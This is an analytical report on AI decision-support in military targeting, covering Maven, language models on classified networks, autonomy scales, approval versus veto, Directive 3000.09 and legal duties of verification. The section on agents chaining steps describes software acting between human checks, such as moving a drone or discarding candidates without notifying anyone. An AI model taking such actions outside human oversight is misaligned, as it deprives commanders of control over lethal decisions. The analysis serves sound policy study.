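# Degrees of autonomy in AI targeting systems, and what human decision means when machines analyse faster than people

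## How a target is chosen and where AI enters the process

Before an armed force attacks something from a distance, people have to find it, work out what it is, judge whether they are allowed to attack it and pick a weapon. Militaries call this work targeting, and they call the repeating sequence of steps the targeting cycle. Much of the work consists of studying satellite pictures, drone video, intercepted messages and reports. Over the past decade, armed forces have passed more and more of it to artificial intelligence (AI). In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of one software platform, the Maven Smart System, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. US officials regularly stress that they have no plans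 to delegate targeting decisions to such systems, as Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang record in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024).

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS), which is software that uses AI to analyse data and gives people information, predictions or recommendations, but does not itself apply force. Computers helped with targeting long before AI did. The older programs follow fixed rules, such as a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, so the same input always produces the same output. Machine-learning programs derive their rules from examples. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that watches over the laws of war, describes how they work in the opening remarks to its 2024 report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. To identify a missile, such a program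 measures how closely an object matches the examples labelled "missile" in its training data. The output is therefore a degree of similarity, which an enemy can shift by deliberately deceiving the program. Nadibaidze and colleagues sort AI-DSS into those that describe what the data contain, those that forecast what may happen and those that recommend what to do.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. One example is a flying munition that circles over a district and dives on whatever matches the stored radar signature of a missile launcher. An AI-DSS could use the same recognition software, but it would mark the match on a screen, and no attack would follow until a person acted on it. There are many degrees of autonomy between the two, and Nadibaidze and colleagues think forces probably use AI-DSS together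 with weapons that have autonomous functions. They are also somewhat cautious about the word "support", because it presupposes that the software strengthens the person's part in the decision.

### Maven, from drone footage to strike orders

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones filmed far more than its analysts could watch. By 2019 the footage from the Middle East came to more than four million hours. Thousands of people labelled and sorted images to train computer-vision models, which find and classify objects in pictures. Before the end of 2017, intelligence units were using these models against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The project was also meant from the start to spread AI across the whole department, and its director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, called it "that pathfinder, that spark" (quoted in Allen, 2017). Google, an early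 technology partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, which specialises in combining data, became the main industry partner.

The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, describes its founding chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, as an intelligence officer who wanted to get AI past the intelligence staffs and straight to the people who run operations (Hendrix 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Manson). The Maven Smart System came out of that aim. The original tool helped analysts see what was in a video, and the new platform also lets users order a strike. By 2024 US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources, and in February 2024 the command relied on it for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the command's chief technology officer, said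 at the time that Maven found possible targets, people double-checked them, and the software did not decide to strike.

The platform has spread a good deal since then. A May 2024 contract extended it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the top-level headquarters of US forces (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). In October 2026 the Marine Corps announced access for all its commands, including reserves (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a talk that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). In the same talk, he said he wants a "golden thread" that connects sensor data, aggregation, display and decision-making (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*).

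Large language models, which can answer questions in ordinary prose, arrived later. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic to bring its model Claude onto classified networks. Users could now question Maven in natural language. Newsmax reported in April 2026 that this opened the system to a much wider range of people. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven, told Manson that the models can also take in thousands of computer-vision detections, find patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action.

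Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded with a designation that obliges its vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that Claude had "already been replaced" (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that he named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as successors, along with models an institution can host itself, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar speaks as the supplier, but there is also sworn testimony about one of these models. Stanley stated in a court filing that a "Grok Gov Model", a version of xAI's Grok, was already operating within Maven, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI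 Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*. The Decoder adds that he counted Grok among four models that support critical operations on Secret and Top-Secret networks. In the same testimony, he praised Grok's efficiency and credited Maven with strikes on 2,000 Iranian targets in 96 hours. CSIS, however, cites press reports that Claude was used in that campaign. Both models may have been running, and neither account shows what a language model contributed to any particular strike.

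### One target, from the first image to the damage assessment

Suppose missiles fired from one country have been hitting a port. A long truck in that country, parked in a yard beside a three-storey block of flats, may be a missile launcher. Armed forces differ in how they name and divide the steps that follow.

Timings from before AI tend to cover the whole targeting process rather than single steps. Sankar says that planning 1,000 strikes for one day used to take 50 people two weeks. Manson told Hendrix that Central Command speaks of processes that took hours or days. Targeting could be fast, but this required many people. The targeting team reputed to be the most efficient in US military history, which worked in the Iraq war, had more than 2,000 staff.

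The cycle starts with a commander's aim, such as stopping missile attacks. The planning staff turn that aim into kinds of target, such as launchers, missile stores and radars, and draw up a no-strike list of places to leave alone. AI can simulate how an enemy might respond to a plan, but Nadibaidze and colleagues found few details of its use at this level as of September 2024. Most of the systems they could document are used further down the process.

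Next, somebody has to find the truck. Imagery analysts used to search satellite images by eye, and some images went unsearched. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's pictures. Now a computer-vision model scans the new image and draws a yellow box round the truck, with the label "missile launcher" and a score of, say, 0.82. The score measures how closely the shape in the picture matches the launchers in the training data. It doesn't show whether an attack would be lawful or who lives in the flats. An analyst then confirms or corrects the label. The staff now have a detection, which is a label on a picture, but not yet a nomination, which is a proposal to make the truck a target.

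Checking used to take most of the time. Analysts need to know whether the truck is still there, whose it is and who is near it, and the evidence is in radar images, intercepted radio traffic, drone video and old reports. These were on separate systems, and analysts sometimes worked from printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor recalls that his people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering the data and 3 per cent analysing it. Maven puts the feeds on one map. For the truck, the map shows a second sighting by a radar satellite that night and radio signals of a type that launcher crews use. It also shows a match with a known site, because a six-year-old database entry lists the yard as an army vehicle depot. Maven marks no-strike zones with a blue box, but the flats have none because nobody ever put them on the list. The software has matched everything correctly, but an analyst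 has to notice the age of the entry and ask for fresh drone video. The video shows a tarpaulin over the truck and washing on the balconies of the flats.

A targeting officer now nominates the truck. Software ranks it third among sixty-one nominations, based on their importance to the commander's aim and how soon they are likely to move. A military lawyer then advises on the rules of war, three of which matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets and to spare civilians and civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or limit civilian harm. So the lawyer asks whether the truck really is a launcher, whether the expected harm to families living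 a few metres away would be excessive, and whether a smaller bomb or a later strike would spare them.

Software can model the blast and estimate the damage to the flats. The ICRC accepts such aids but holds that people must make the legal judgements themselves. It also holds that anyone who relied on a single system's output to classify an object as a military target would probably fail in their duty to assess all available information.

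To pair a target with a weapon, people once had to move its details across eight or nine systems, "literally moving detections left and right", in Stanley's words. In Maven, the detection becomes an entry in the commander's workflow. The user selects the yellow box, and the platform shows the aircraft, drones or artillery in the area with their time to strike, distance and fuel. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks candidates. A language model can then describe the choices in plain words, much as Palantir showed in a 2023 demonstration, when the features were still only planned. For the truck, the draft offers three options: rocket artillery within six minutes, a jet with a smaller bomb within twenty, or a drone to follow the truck until it is away from the flats.

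The draft goes to the officer authorised to approve the strike. She reads it, watches the video, asks the lawyer one question and chooses the jet. An operator sends the order from the same platform that produced the yellow box. The pilot can still abort if people walk into the yard, but nobody enters, and the bomb hits the truck.

In the last step, assessment, analysts compare pictures from before and after the strike, and a computer-vision model can mark what has changed. The truck has burnt out and the near wall of the flats has come down, but nobody can tell from above whether the wreck was a launcher or a mobile crane, or who was at home. The planning staff either close the entry or ask for another look, and the cycle starts again.

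Formally, one officer decided to destroy the truck, and her part took a few minutes. By then a model had picked it out of thousands of images, an analyst had accepted the label, an algorithm had moved it to third place, and a draft had narrowed the options to three. Some of this division of labour is older than AI. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, so the approving officer has long depended on other people's work. Clubic reports that Sankar defends the use of AI in targeting on similar grounds, describing targeting as a process rather than a choice left to the machine. But a process can include one or more choices, and people who agree on what happened at every step of the launcher case may still disagree about which steps make up the decision.

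## What a "relatively high degree of autonomy" means

A newspaper could report that the software in the launcher case has a "relatively high degree of autonomy", the officer who approved the strike could say that she made the decision herself, and both could be right. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) uses "autonomy" for functions that a system can perform without human intervention, such as intelligence analysis, mobility and targeting. A drone that flies itself home has autonomy in mobility but may have none in targeting, so the phrase means little unless the writer names the task. "Relatively" also needs a comparison, since the same software looks very autonomous beside a staff that carried printouts between terminals, but hardly autonomous at all beside a landmine. What the machine does if the person does nothing also matters a great deal.

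Statements about military AI can sound contradictory because they refer to different tasks. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, describes current systems as capable of "autonomously conducting data synthesis, threat analyses and prioritization, and mission-relevant task execution". According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Much of this is compatible, because software can merge data and rank threats by itself while people choose and strike the targets. It is less clear whether "task execution" includes strikes, and INSS goes on to discuss using such AI on weapon platforms.

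### Ten levels between a person and a computer

In 1978, long before AI targeting, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how people could control undersea robots. They drew up a ten-level scale for dividing a choice between a person and a computer. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens reworded the scale in 2000, and most people now quote that version. The table paraphrases it and applies each level to the strike on the truck.

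| Level | What the computer does | What this would mean for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person takes every decision and action | Staff list the weapons in range themselves and pick one |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists every aircraft, drone and gun in range |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few | The draft offers artillery, the jet or the drone |
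| 4 | Suggests one option | The draft offers only the jet |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The order goes to the jet when the officer presses "approve" |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then carries it out | The order goes after two minutes unless she stops it |
| 7 | Carries it out, then always informs the person | The order goes and she receives a notice |
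| 8 | Informs the person only if asked | She learns of the order if she looks for it |
| 9 | Informs the person only if the computer decides to | She learns of the order if the software flags it |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The order goes and she has no part in it |

Armed forces usually speak of the "loop" instead. A human is in the loop when the machine waits for approval, as it does up to level 5. At level 6 the human is on the loop, because the machine proceeds unless a supervisor stops it. From level 7 upwards the human is out of the loop for that action and hears about it afterwards, if at all. The two vocabularies don't match exactly. For example, the crew of a gun that fires repeated bursts may be too late to stop the first burst but still in time to stop the next.

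The scale works well for one operator, one computer and one choice. Targeting involves dozens of people and many choices, and how much the computer does varies from one choice to the next. In the launcher case, a model searched thousands of images that no analyst looked at, yet a person sent the order. A single number for the whole process would average very different levels of autonomy.

### Rating four functions separately

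In the same 2000 paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. They rated each function separately, from low to high. The ten-level scale applies mainly to selecting a decision, so the other functions need their own measures. Acquisition rates low if a computer only points a sensor, and high if it filters what the operator sees. In analysis, software that projects a ship's course might rate low, and software that merges several readings into a single value might rate higher. The rating for carrying out a decision depends on how much of the work people still do by hand. In the paper's example, a photocopier rates higher if it also collates and staples.

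In the launcher case, the software rates high on autonomy in acquiring information. The model searched the images and Maven combined radar, radio and database records on one map, though an analyst asked for fresh drone video. The software also rates fairly high on autonomy in analysis. It compared the truck with its training examples, gave it a score of 0.82 and linked it to the old depot. An analyst confirmed the label and had to spot that the depot entry was six years old.

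Selecting a decision rates around level 3, because an algorithm ranked the truck third among sixty-one nominations and the draft offered three ways to act against it. Carrying out the decision rates low, because an officer approved the strike, an operator sent the order, and a pilot flew the jet and could still abort.

A small change to the software would make the profile more lopsided. If the screen had shown the officer a single recommendation, to hit this truck with this jet, with the reasons already written out, the computer would have done all the choosing except for the acceptance. This is still level 4 on the ten-level scale, because the scale reserves its upper half for computers that also act. That is a weakness of the scale, since it mixes how much of a choice the computer makes with whether it carries the choice out. Judged by choosing alone, such an AI-DSS would rate high on the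 first three functions and low on the fourth. It would then be fair to say both that the system was highly autonomous in producing the recommendation and that a human decided to act on it.

Two existing kinds of weapon have quite different profiles. A ship's close-in defence gun is its last protection against missiles. The gun's own radar finds and tracks whatever is flying fast towards the ship, and in automatic mode the gun fires unless the crew stop it. A loitering anti-radar weapon is a circling munition of the kind described earlier that targets enemy radars. People choose the area, the time and the type of radar before they launch it.

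| System | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting a decision | Carrying it out | If nobody does anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-DSS in the launcher case | High | Fairly high, with an analyst checking | About level 3 | Low | No strike |
| Ship's close-in gun, automatic mode | High | High, but on a narrow question | Level 6, close to 7 when time is short | High | The gun fires |
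| Loitering anti-radar weapon without a radio link, after launch | High | High, but on a narrow question | Level 10, within limits that people set before launch | High | It attacks a matching radar |

A simple machine can rate high in this table. The anti-radar weapon gets the highest rating for selection, though it only compares a signal with a stored pattern. The AI-DSS handles far more kinds of evidence but leaves the attack to people.

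The ratings also do not measure danger. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, lists reasons why some existing weapons have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer ones. The older weapons stay in one place, their users are next to them, and they respond to simple target profiles. The gun moves with its ship but otherwise fits this description fairly well, because its crew are on board and can see when an airliner or a friendly helicopter is near. Of these features, a loitering weapon far from its launcher has only the simple target profile.

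*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), adds that machine-learning systems do not behave in a reliably predictable way in conditions unlike their training examples. ARI is worried about proposals to extend the use of such systems from air defence to cities and ground operations. Two weapons could have identical rows in the table even if one used fixed rules over open sea and the other used a trained model over a crowded street, and a commander would have good reason to trust only the first.

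### From "acts if approved" to "acts unless vetoed"

Most steps on the ten-level scale change how much work the computer does, but the step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the officer doesn't respond. If the officer is asleep, overloaded, cut off or undecided, the strike goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

Suppose software sends a reviewer 100 recommendations in an hour, ten of them wrong. A proper check takes three minutes, so she can check 20. On average, two of those are wrong, and she catches both. If the system needs her approval to act, 18 strikes go ahead, all of them correct, and 80 recommendations wait. If it acts on everything she hasn't vetoed by the end of the hour, 98 strikes go ahead, and eight of them are wrong. She is equally careful in both cases, and all eight wrong strikes come from recommendations she didn't have time to check.

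Armed forces sometimes want the veto because it allows more correct strikes, 72 more in the hour in this example. When a missile is seconds away from a ship, a recommendation that waits for approval is useless, and a false alarm over open water may waste only ammunition. For a truck beside a block of flats, a mistaken strike is worse than a missed one. Waiting gives the crew of a real launcher time to fire again or drive off, which may well lead to deaths in the port, but a wrong strike could kill families who live a few metres away. So the choice between approval and veto depends on how the harm from missing a target compares with the harm from a mistaken strike, and on how many recommendations a person can examine in the time available.

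The difference also depends on the reviewer checking each proposed strike before she approves it. If she presses "approve" a hundred times without looking, all ten wrong strikes go ahead, just as they would if the machine had acted on her silence.

A broken radio link raises the question of silence again. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, point out that most of today's drones depend on a continuous link to an operator and fall or drift off course if jamming cuts it. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) discusses one remedy, "last mile targeting", in which AI takes over for a weapon that has only limited autonomy or has lost its operator. If the software only keeps the drone on course for the tank the pilot had picked, it is carrying out the pilot's decision. If it may look for another tank when the first one disappears, jamming has moved the weapon from level 5 to level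 7 or beyond, without anybody choosing that for this attack.

### How a computer can shape a choice at low levels

A system with a low level of autonomy can still have a large influence on which targets officers consider. In the launcher case, the map might show only detections above a certain score. The truck appears if the limit is 0.80 but not if it is 0.85, in which case no officer ever decides whether to strike it. Whoever set the limit probably did so months earlier, without this yard in mind.

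Ranking has a similar effect whenever there are more nominations than people have time to check. If the staff can examine ten a day, they will get to the one ranked third, while the one ranked thirtieth waits. A different ranking formula would put different trucks in front of the same officer, so she would approve different strikes even though her authority and the level on the scale stayed the same.

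The list of options also matters. The officer had three, and none was to send somebody to check on the ground whether the truck was a launcher or a mobile crane. She could have asked for that, but only if she had thought of it herself. Even at level 2, where the computer offers a "complete" set of options, somebody must first define what belongs in the set.

Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that target prioritisation influences which potential targets users see and focus on. They add that the risk of a distorted picture may come from a design choice rather than from human error. This influence is hard to review afterwards because a detection that fell below the system's threshold may leave no trace that anyone would think to look for, whereas an officer's refusal of a recommendation can be recorded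 under her name.

### Where decision support ends and a weapon begins

In their comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun divide the targeting cycle into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase. AI-DSS can be used in all four, although Blanchard and Bruun think their use for setting goals is still more aspiration than reality.

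In the execution phase, an AI-DSS may perform a quite narrow task. One of their examples is an Israeli system that reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a person already chosen as a target is at a given place. Such a tool is highly autonomous in acquiring information but plays no part in carrying out an attack. Its alert may still determine when an attack happens and who else is there at the time.

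For them, the main difference is how each kind of system relates to a decision. People who use an autonomous weapon decide in advance and in general terms, for instance to attack radars of a certain type in a certain area. The weapon then turns that decision into an attack on a particular radar. With an AI-DSS, a person makes the particular decision based on what the software shows.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by an AI-DSS causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Precautions for autonomous weapons therefore include limits on target type, area and duration, and a switch to stop the weapon. For an AI-DSS, the important precaution is that users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output.

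Blanchard and Bruun then describe the US Patriot air-defence system, which doesn't fit the SIPRI distinction neatly. In its manual mode, the operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected. In its "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target without the operator. The hardware and software are the same in both modes, so the system's classification depends on its configuration, the rules of engagement and the orders in force at the time. They suggest that governments look at the conditions under which a system operates, what it can technically do (including whether it is connected to a weapon), and who must authorise what. The Patriot case makes the distinction unclear mostly at the moment of firing. The distinction still works well for programs that only write target lists for next week, because they have no auto-fire mode.

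A more radical objection is that "AI" is too coarse a category for any general verdict. *Stop Saying "AI"* argues for judging particular systems instead of AI in the military domain as a whole. It treats intelligence processing, target nomination and AI in weapons separately. Maven's parts, for example, fail in different ways. The vision model may mistake a crane for a launcher, the database may be out of date, and the language model may leave out the washing on the balconies. A reviewer couldn't tell from a single rating for Maven which of these failures to look for.

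The objection is right about ratings, but it is harder to apply to rules. A government can't write a separate law for every model, especially when suppliers replace models within months, so it needs categories. A category based on what the system does when nobody responds will still make sense after the next software update. "Uses AI" is a much poorer category. A landmine contains no AI, but Blanchard and Bruun note that some people class it as an autonomous weapon.

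### Directive 3000.09 and the dispute over its wording

The US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It calls a weapon system autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets" with no further action from an operator. This includes operator-supervised weapons, which people can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected. It may use software to find, track, prioritise and point out potential targets, provided the operator keeps control over the decision to select.

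On the ten-level scale, the directive's threshold for an autonomous weapon falls between levels 5 and 6. The ship's gun in automatic mode counts as one, even with a sailor's hand on the switch.

Whether the software selected the truck depends on what "select" means. The 2012 edition of the directive defined target selection as the determination that a target is to be engaged. By that definition, only the officer selected the truck, even though the model had picked it out of thousands of images. In everyday English, the model did much of the selecting. The Pentagon official who told Bloomberg that AI does not autonomously select targets could therefore be correct in the directive's sense and still mislead readers who know only the everyday meaning.

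The directive's central standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise such judgment. It doesn't fix a level. The United States explained in a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because no single level suits every situation. The judgment may therefore come hours before the attack, when a commander decides where to send a loitering weapon. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service. Exemptions include supervised weapons that defend ships and bases. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said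 that the directive prohibits no particular weapon.

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, said that neither the directive nor any other department policy required a human in the loop. Many people believe otherwise, including some very senior ones. In 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, said that a human had to be involved in any decision to use lethal force against another human, and he thought this was well within current policy.

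The belief has persisted since the revision. In June 2026 a Defense Department official claimed that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This may be true of how US forces behave, but it is hard to defend as a reading of the directive, which defines and regulates weapons that engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Those provisions would be unnecessary if an operator always had to approve the engagement.

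By then the directive was already due for an update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise it and ordered a review every year after that. As of early October it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new edition, and no public text yet shows what, if anything, has changed.

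The memorandum gives a few hints about the direction of policy. The update is meant to make the adoption of AI deliberate, and the systems are to "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not contain the phrases "human judgment" or "in the loop". It does require AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A weapon that acts unless a supervisor stops it would meet that definition. A weapon that acts first and reports afterwards arguably would too, if corrective action can mean stopping the next attack. The Pentagon could keep the old standard alongside the new term, and the memorandum also provides for a classified annex. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes signs of a wider loosening. Earlier in 2026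 the department decided that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that it would reassess its previous restraints.

Commentators disagree about how much of the directive needs to change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, accepts that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, but thinks an update is enough. INSS considers the directive good and necessary, but too limited in scope and depth given recent progress in AI.

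Bondar and Mande of CSIS want to change the central definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any agent, whether in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated. They argue that people take "weapon system" to mean the thing that flies, while the choice of what to hit is moving into the software that directs many drones at once. The change would close a gap, because a force could otherwise buy simple drones, use a program on a server to choose all the targets, and claim that no single drone selects anything.

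Bondar and Mande go beyond their own definition, however, when they write that the directive would then cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. The software in the launcher case fits this broader wording because its yellow box led to the destruction of a truck, but it doesn't fit the definition because nothing happened until the officer approved. If the Pentagon adopted the broader wording, most targeting software would come under rules written for weapons that fire by themselves. Under the narrower definition, an AI-DSS would stay outside those rules until somebody replaced human approval with a human veto. Bondar and Mande expect software to select and engage targets without a human in the loop soon, so the difference may matter less to them than to a lawyer who has to apply the text now.

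### Agents that chain several steps

Software agents make all these ratings harder to apply. An agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that breaks a goal into steps, uses other software to carry them out and chooses each next step based on the result. The Pentagon announced in June 2026 that it was building a network of them. Cameron Stanley, its AI chief, said it would keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision", NDTV reported. The US targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes systems further in the future, in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them.

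Suppose an agent had handled the truck. A planner asks it about launchers within range of the port. The agent searches the satellite archive, runs the vision model and drops forty weak candidates. Then it sends a drone to film the yard, checks the radio records and writes one nomination with a recommended weapon. An officer reads the nomination and approves the strike. On the four functions this looks much like the original case, with a low rating for carrying out, even though the agent has carried out a good deal. Moving the drone was a physical action, though not a lethal one, and the agent took it at level 7 if the planner received only a notice. It may also have left another site unobserved.

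So the four functions now repeat inside every step instead of running once in sequence, and each step can have its own level of autonomy. The system may wait for approval before a strike, move the drone unless somebody objects, and discard weak candidates without notifying anyone. To rate such a system, a person needs to know which actions it may take, what happens with each if no one responds, and how many steps it takes between human checks.

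Errors can build up between those checks. If each of five steps is right 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, all five will be right only about 77 per cent of the time. Real chains may do better if a later step exposes an earlier mistake, or worse if it repeats the mistake in more confident prose. The officer at the end reads a finished nomination, so to find a mistake in the second step, she or her staff would have to open the record of that step and understand it.

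An agent could change the level of autonomy from one target to the next. A controller program might compare the vision model's score with a limit based on how much risk the commander accepts, and require a human check only when the score is below that limit. With the limit at 0.85, the truck's score of 0.82 would send the nomination to an analyst, who might notice that the depot entry is six years old and request new video. With the limit at 0.80, the nomination would go straight to the officer, with the old entry counted as supporting evidence. The score does not show whether the database is out of date. In both cases the officer approves the strike, so the force can truthfully say that a human was in the loop.

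## The view that the person who authorises the strike still decides

US officials hold that the officer who authorises a strike makes the decision, whatever software her staff used, and that she and her superiors answer for it. This is a stronger claim than saying a human was in the loop. As Lyngaas reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2026: "We follow the law and humans make decisions. AI is not making lethal decisions."

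For the war in Iran, this view is largely a claim about Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, and his officers. His predecessor, the retired general Michael Kurilla, said the command had built a system that could handle more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, and that Cooper was using it against Iran and "improving it every day". If the official view is right, Cooper's officers decided on their strikes in the same sense as commanders did before AI.

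### Commanders have always relied on other people's analysis

A general who approved a raid on Baghdad in 1991 read a folder that analysts had compiled and trusted them about what the building was, without studying the photographs himself. Hardly anyone would say that the analysts decided on the raid. Maven changes how the folder is compiled, so anyone who thinks the general decided needs a reason to deny that an officer with a more complete and up-to-date folder also decides.

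In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, David Deptula, the principal attack planner of that 1991 air campaign, accepts AI that supports the kill chain (the process of finding and striking targets) but objects to AI that controls it. In the same article, Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalls that his staff left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. In his experience, then, information that machines didn't analyse often went unanalysed.

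Speed can also help the person who decides. With the older process, the file on the truck might have reached the officer in the evening, with pictures from the morning. With Maven, she watches video from a few minutes ago. She has the same power to refuse as before, and she loses nothing unless somebody also cuts her reading time.

Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, makes a legal version of the argument. He told Lyngaas that AI is only as good as its data, "no different than humans". After a mistaken strike, such as the one on a school in Minab, investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including any AI output, just as they would with a human informant. But Corn compares the current pace to sprinting with scissors. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, expects the need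 for lawyers to grow at every stage from buying a weapon to firing it.

### What the law requires of the person who attacks

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States never ratified it but accepts that its forces must follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS), says that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and rules out any transfer of responsibility to a machine. The Pentagon takes the same position. One of its officials told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with the operator and the chain of command.

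The law judges a commander by what she could know when she acted. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic had much of northern Norway destroyed because he expected Soviet troops to pursue his retreating army. The pursuit never came, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge in 1948 because the danger could honestly have looked real to him at the time.

Lawyers now speak of the "reasonable military commander", which *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes as the standard of what a trained and competent commander would decide in good faith, under similar conditions and with the same information. Good faith alone isn't enough, as the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal's 2003 judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić shows. The tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after "making reasonable use of the information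 available".

None of these rules sets a minimum time for a decision, and the time available may range from seconds for a pilot to weeks for a planning staff. Lyngaas points out that the law also does not explicitly limit where in the process armed forces may use AI. An officer who approves a sound nomination in two minutes breaks no rule simply by being quick, but she or the staff she relies on must have done the checking that the law requires.

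### How much checking a machine's score calls for

Article 57 of the protocol sets out the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations. How much the officer in the launcher case has to do depends partly on what the officer can conclude from the truck's score of 0.82.

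The score measures only similarity, so it doesn't mean the truck has an 82 per cent chance of being a launcher. Even a good model can be wrong about most of what it flags if real targets are rare. Suppose a region has 10,000 long trucks, of which 20 are launchers, and the model flags 90 per cent of the launchers and 1 per cent of the other trucks. It would flag 18 launchers and about 100 other trucks, so a flagged truck would have roughly a 15 per cent chance of being a launcher. No reasonable commander could bomb it on that basis. The ICRC seems right that relying on a single system's output would probably breach the duty.

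More evidence changes the odds if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first piece. Suppose that radio signals of the type launcher crews use are fifty times as common near launchers as near ordinary trucks. One such signal would raise the chance that the vehicle is a launcher from 15 to about 90 per cent. The old database entry adds much less than it seems to, because an army depot of six years ago may be a haulage firm's yard today. A second vision model trained on the same pictures would also add little, since it would tend to make the same mistakes.

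Somebody on the staff therefore has to know which pieces of evidence are independent and how the model has performed in similar places. Lyngaas writes that the commander or her advisers must know where intelligence comes from, whether or not AI has curated it. That is hard when a platform draws on well over a hundred data sources. The general of 1991 could telephone the analyst and ask why he thought the building was a bunker. If nobody can answer the same question about the truck, the officer is in a worse position than the general, even though her folder contains more material.

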